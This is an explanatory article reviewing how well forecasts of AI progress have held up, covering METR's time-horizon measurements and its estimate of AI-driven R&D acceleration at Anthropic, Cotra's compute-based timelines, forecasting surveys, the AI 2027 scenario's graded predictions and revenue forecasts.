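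*METR time horizons now 10x/year* predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of compute. Until METR has enough longer tasks, its measure can't distinguish a slowdown from a continued rise, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks. It added that warning in May 2026 along with its estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

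### The second speed-up

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, reported another change of pace. METR staff had spent eleven weeks at the company with access to internal data and unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported an estimate of 1.9 times the earlier rate on Anthropic's version of the ECI, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

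METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that about 80% of the acceleration came from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. If that is right, economic trends did not predict a second change in the rate of progress, for a different reason from the first.

There are reasons to doubt METR's estimate of Anthropic's speedup. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers, and ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under its other choices of analysis. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR also acknowledged the earlier period might have been unusually slow, which would make the later one look faster. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't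 check the reasoning. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic got the same boost from large-scale reinforcement learning that OpenAI had got a year earlier, which would weaken the case that AI is now speeding up AI research.

Even professional observers had expected less acceleration. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

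### Cotra's compute model

The most ambitious forecast from economic trends is a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, she estimated how much compute it would take to train an AI that could do what people do, then used the growth of spending, the price of compute and the improvement of algorithms to estimate when developers would be able to afford it. Her central estimate was around 2050, which she revised to about 2040 in 2022.

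In a 2026 retrospective quoted by a reader in the comments on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the writer Scott Alexander judged that she had come close on spending and the price of compute. Her large error was in algorithmic progress, which she put at 30% a year when it turned out to be nearer 200%. Over five years, 30% a year compounds to a factor of 3.7 and 200% to a factor of 243, so a forecaster who predicted the data-centre boom correctly could still underestimate effective compute by a factor of 65.

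Cotra had relied mainly on the AlexNet study, which had an easy target, and had named algorithmic progress as the input she was least sure of. A commenter at Astral Codex Ten offers a less flattering explanation, that social pressure had largely settled the conclusion in advance and a higher estimate of algorithmic progress would have led her to adjust something else. Nobody can test that explanation now. It is also too early to call the 2050 date wrong, since there is not yet an AI that everyone accepts as general, though most forecasters now expect one sooner.

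### Panels, surveys and scenarios

Forecasts with deadlines are easier to grade. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, held a tournament for specialists and superforecasters, people with excellent records on general questions. The first survey in the table, by the website AI Digest, attracted 421 people around the start of 2025, mostly through X and a newsletter. The AI Futures Project published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025, and the outcomes shown for it come from the group's own review, *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026).

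| Forecaster | Date | Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2022 | Will AI win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025? | 2.3% | Yes |
| AI specialists | 2022 | The same | 8.6% | Yes |
| AI Digest survey | About January 2025 | Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| AI Digest survey | About January 2025 | Share of Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 2% | 0.6% |
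| AI Futures Project | April 2025 | Best score on SWE-bench Verified (programming), mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| AI Futures Project | April 2025 | OpenAI's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| AI Futures Project | April 2025 | Leading company's advantage, late 2025 | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The Olympiad forecasts were poor, although one event can't show that a low probability was unreasonable. Longer-range forecasts have also shifted. On Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter forecasts, the average estimate for the arrival of general AI fell from about 50 years away in 2020 to about five in early 2025. That question is still open, but such a large revision means that the earlier forecasters did not foresee what came next.

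The forecasts in the AI Digest survey were much more accurate on benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives the median forecasts and the results for the end of 2025. The last column shows the actual gain divided by the predicted gain, both measured from the best scores after OpenAI announced o3.

| Benchmark | Start | Forecast | Result | Actual gain ÷ predicted gain |
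|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.06 |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.04 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.35 |
| Cybench (hacking) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.74 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.56 |

On average, the models' scores rose about 15% more than the median forecast, a small error for a year in which scores rose so much. But individual abilities were much harder to predict. The forecasters were almost exactly right about mathematics, but hacking improved 1.7 times as much as they expected and programming only about half as much. They underestimated hacking partly because some set the trend aside when the test looked hard, and others thought companies would be reluctant to publish high scores.

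This doesn't prove that trend-followers forecast better than everyone else, because Epoch did not sort the forecasts by method and only a few dozen people explained their reasoning. Half of the respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, so their belief in fast progress may have helped them in a fast year, although those with longer timelines did at least as well.

The AI Futures Project concluded that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the speed in its scenario. That figure is an average over categories of predictions. Averaging over the fifteen individual predictions instead gives 75%, largely because seven of them concerned compute, which was mostly on schedule. Progress on time horizons was 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the group's model, but only 66% as fast as in the graph it had published, which contained an error.

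*AI 2027*'s authors moved their expected dates later over 2025. Then METR reported the speed-up at Anthropic, which Mowshowitz considers several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline. The comparison is loose, because the scenario has AI making software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026, which is not quite what METR measured. Still, it shows that a year of slower progress than forecast can mislead if the rate of progress then changes. The scenario's central path also has models completing tasks about three working weeks long with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, but METR's current tasks are far too short to check that.

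### Leaders and revenue

Forecasts about who will be ahead have done worse than forecasts of average capability. *AI 2027* predicted a clearer leader than there was. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*, a review of the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, marks as wrong the series' prediction that secret algorithms would give American companies a lasting advantage, because the best Chinese models were only about three to six months behind. The annual State of AI Report, which covers research, business and politics, grades its own predictions. Of the 69 it made between 2018 and 2025, it counts 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. It's impossible to tell whether that is a good score without knowing how likely each event looked beforehand.

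Revenue matters most for the economic view because it pays for the compute that long-term forecasts assume. The AI Digest respondents were unusually optimistic about AI and were forecasting only one year ahead, yet they underestimated revenue by almost half. Many had assumed it would double or triple in a year, but it grew 4.8-fold. An outdated starting figure in the survey caused part of the error, but Epoch estimates that correcting it would have raised their forecast only to about $19 billion.
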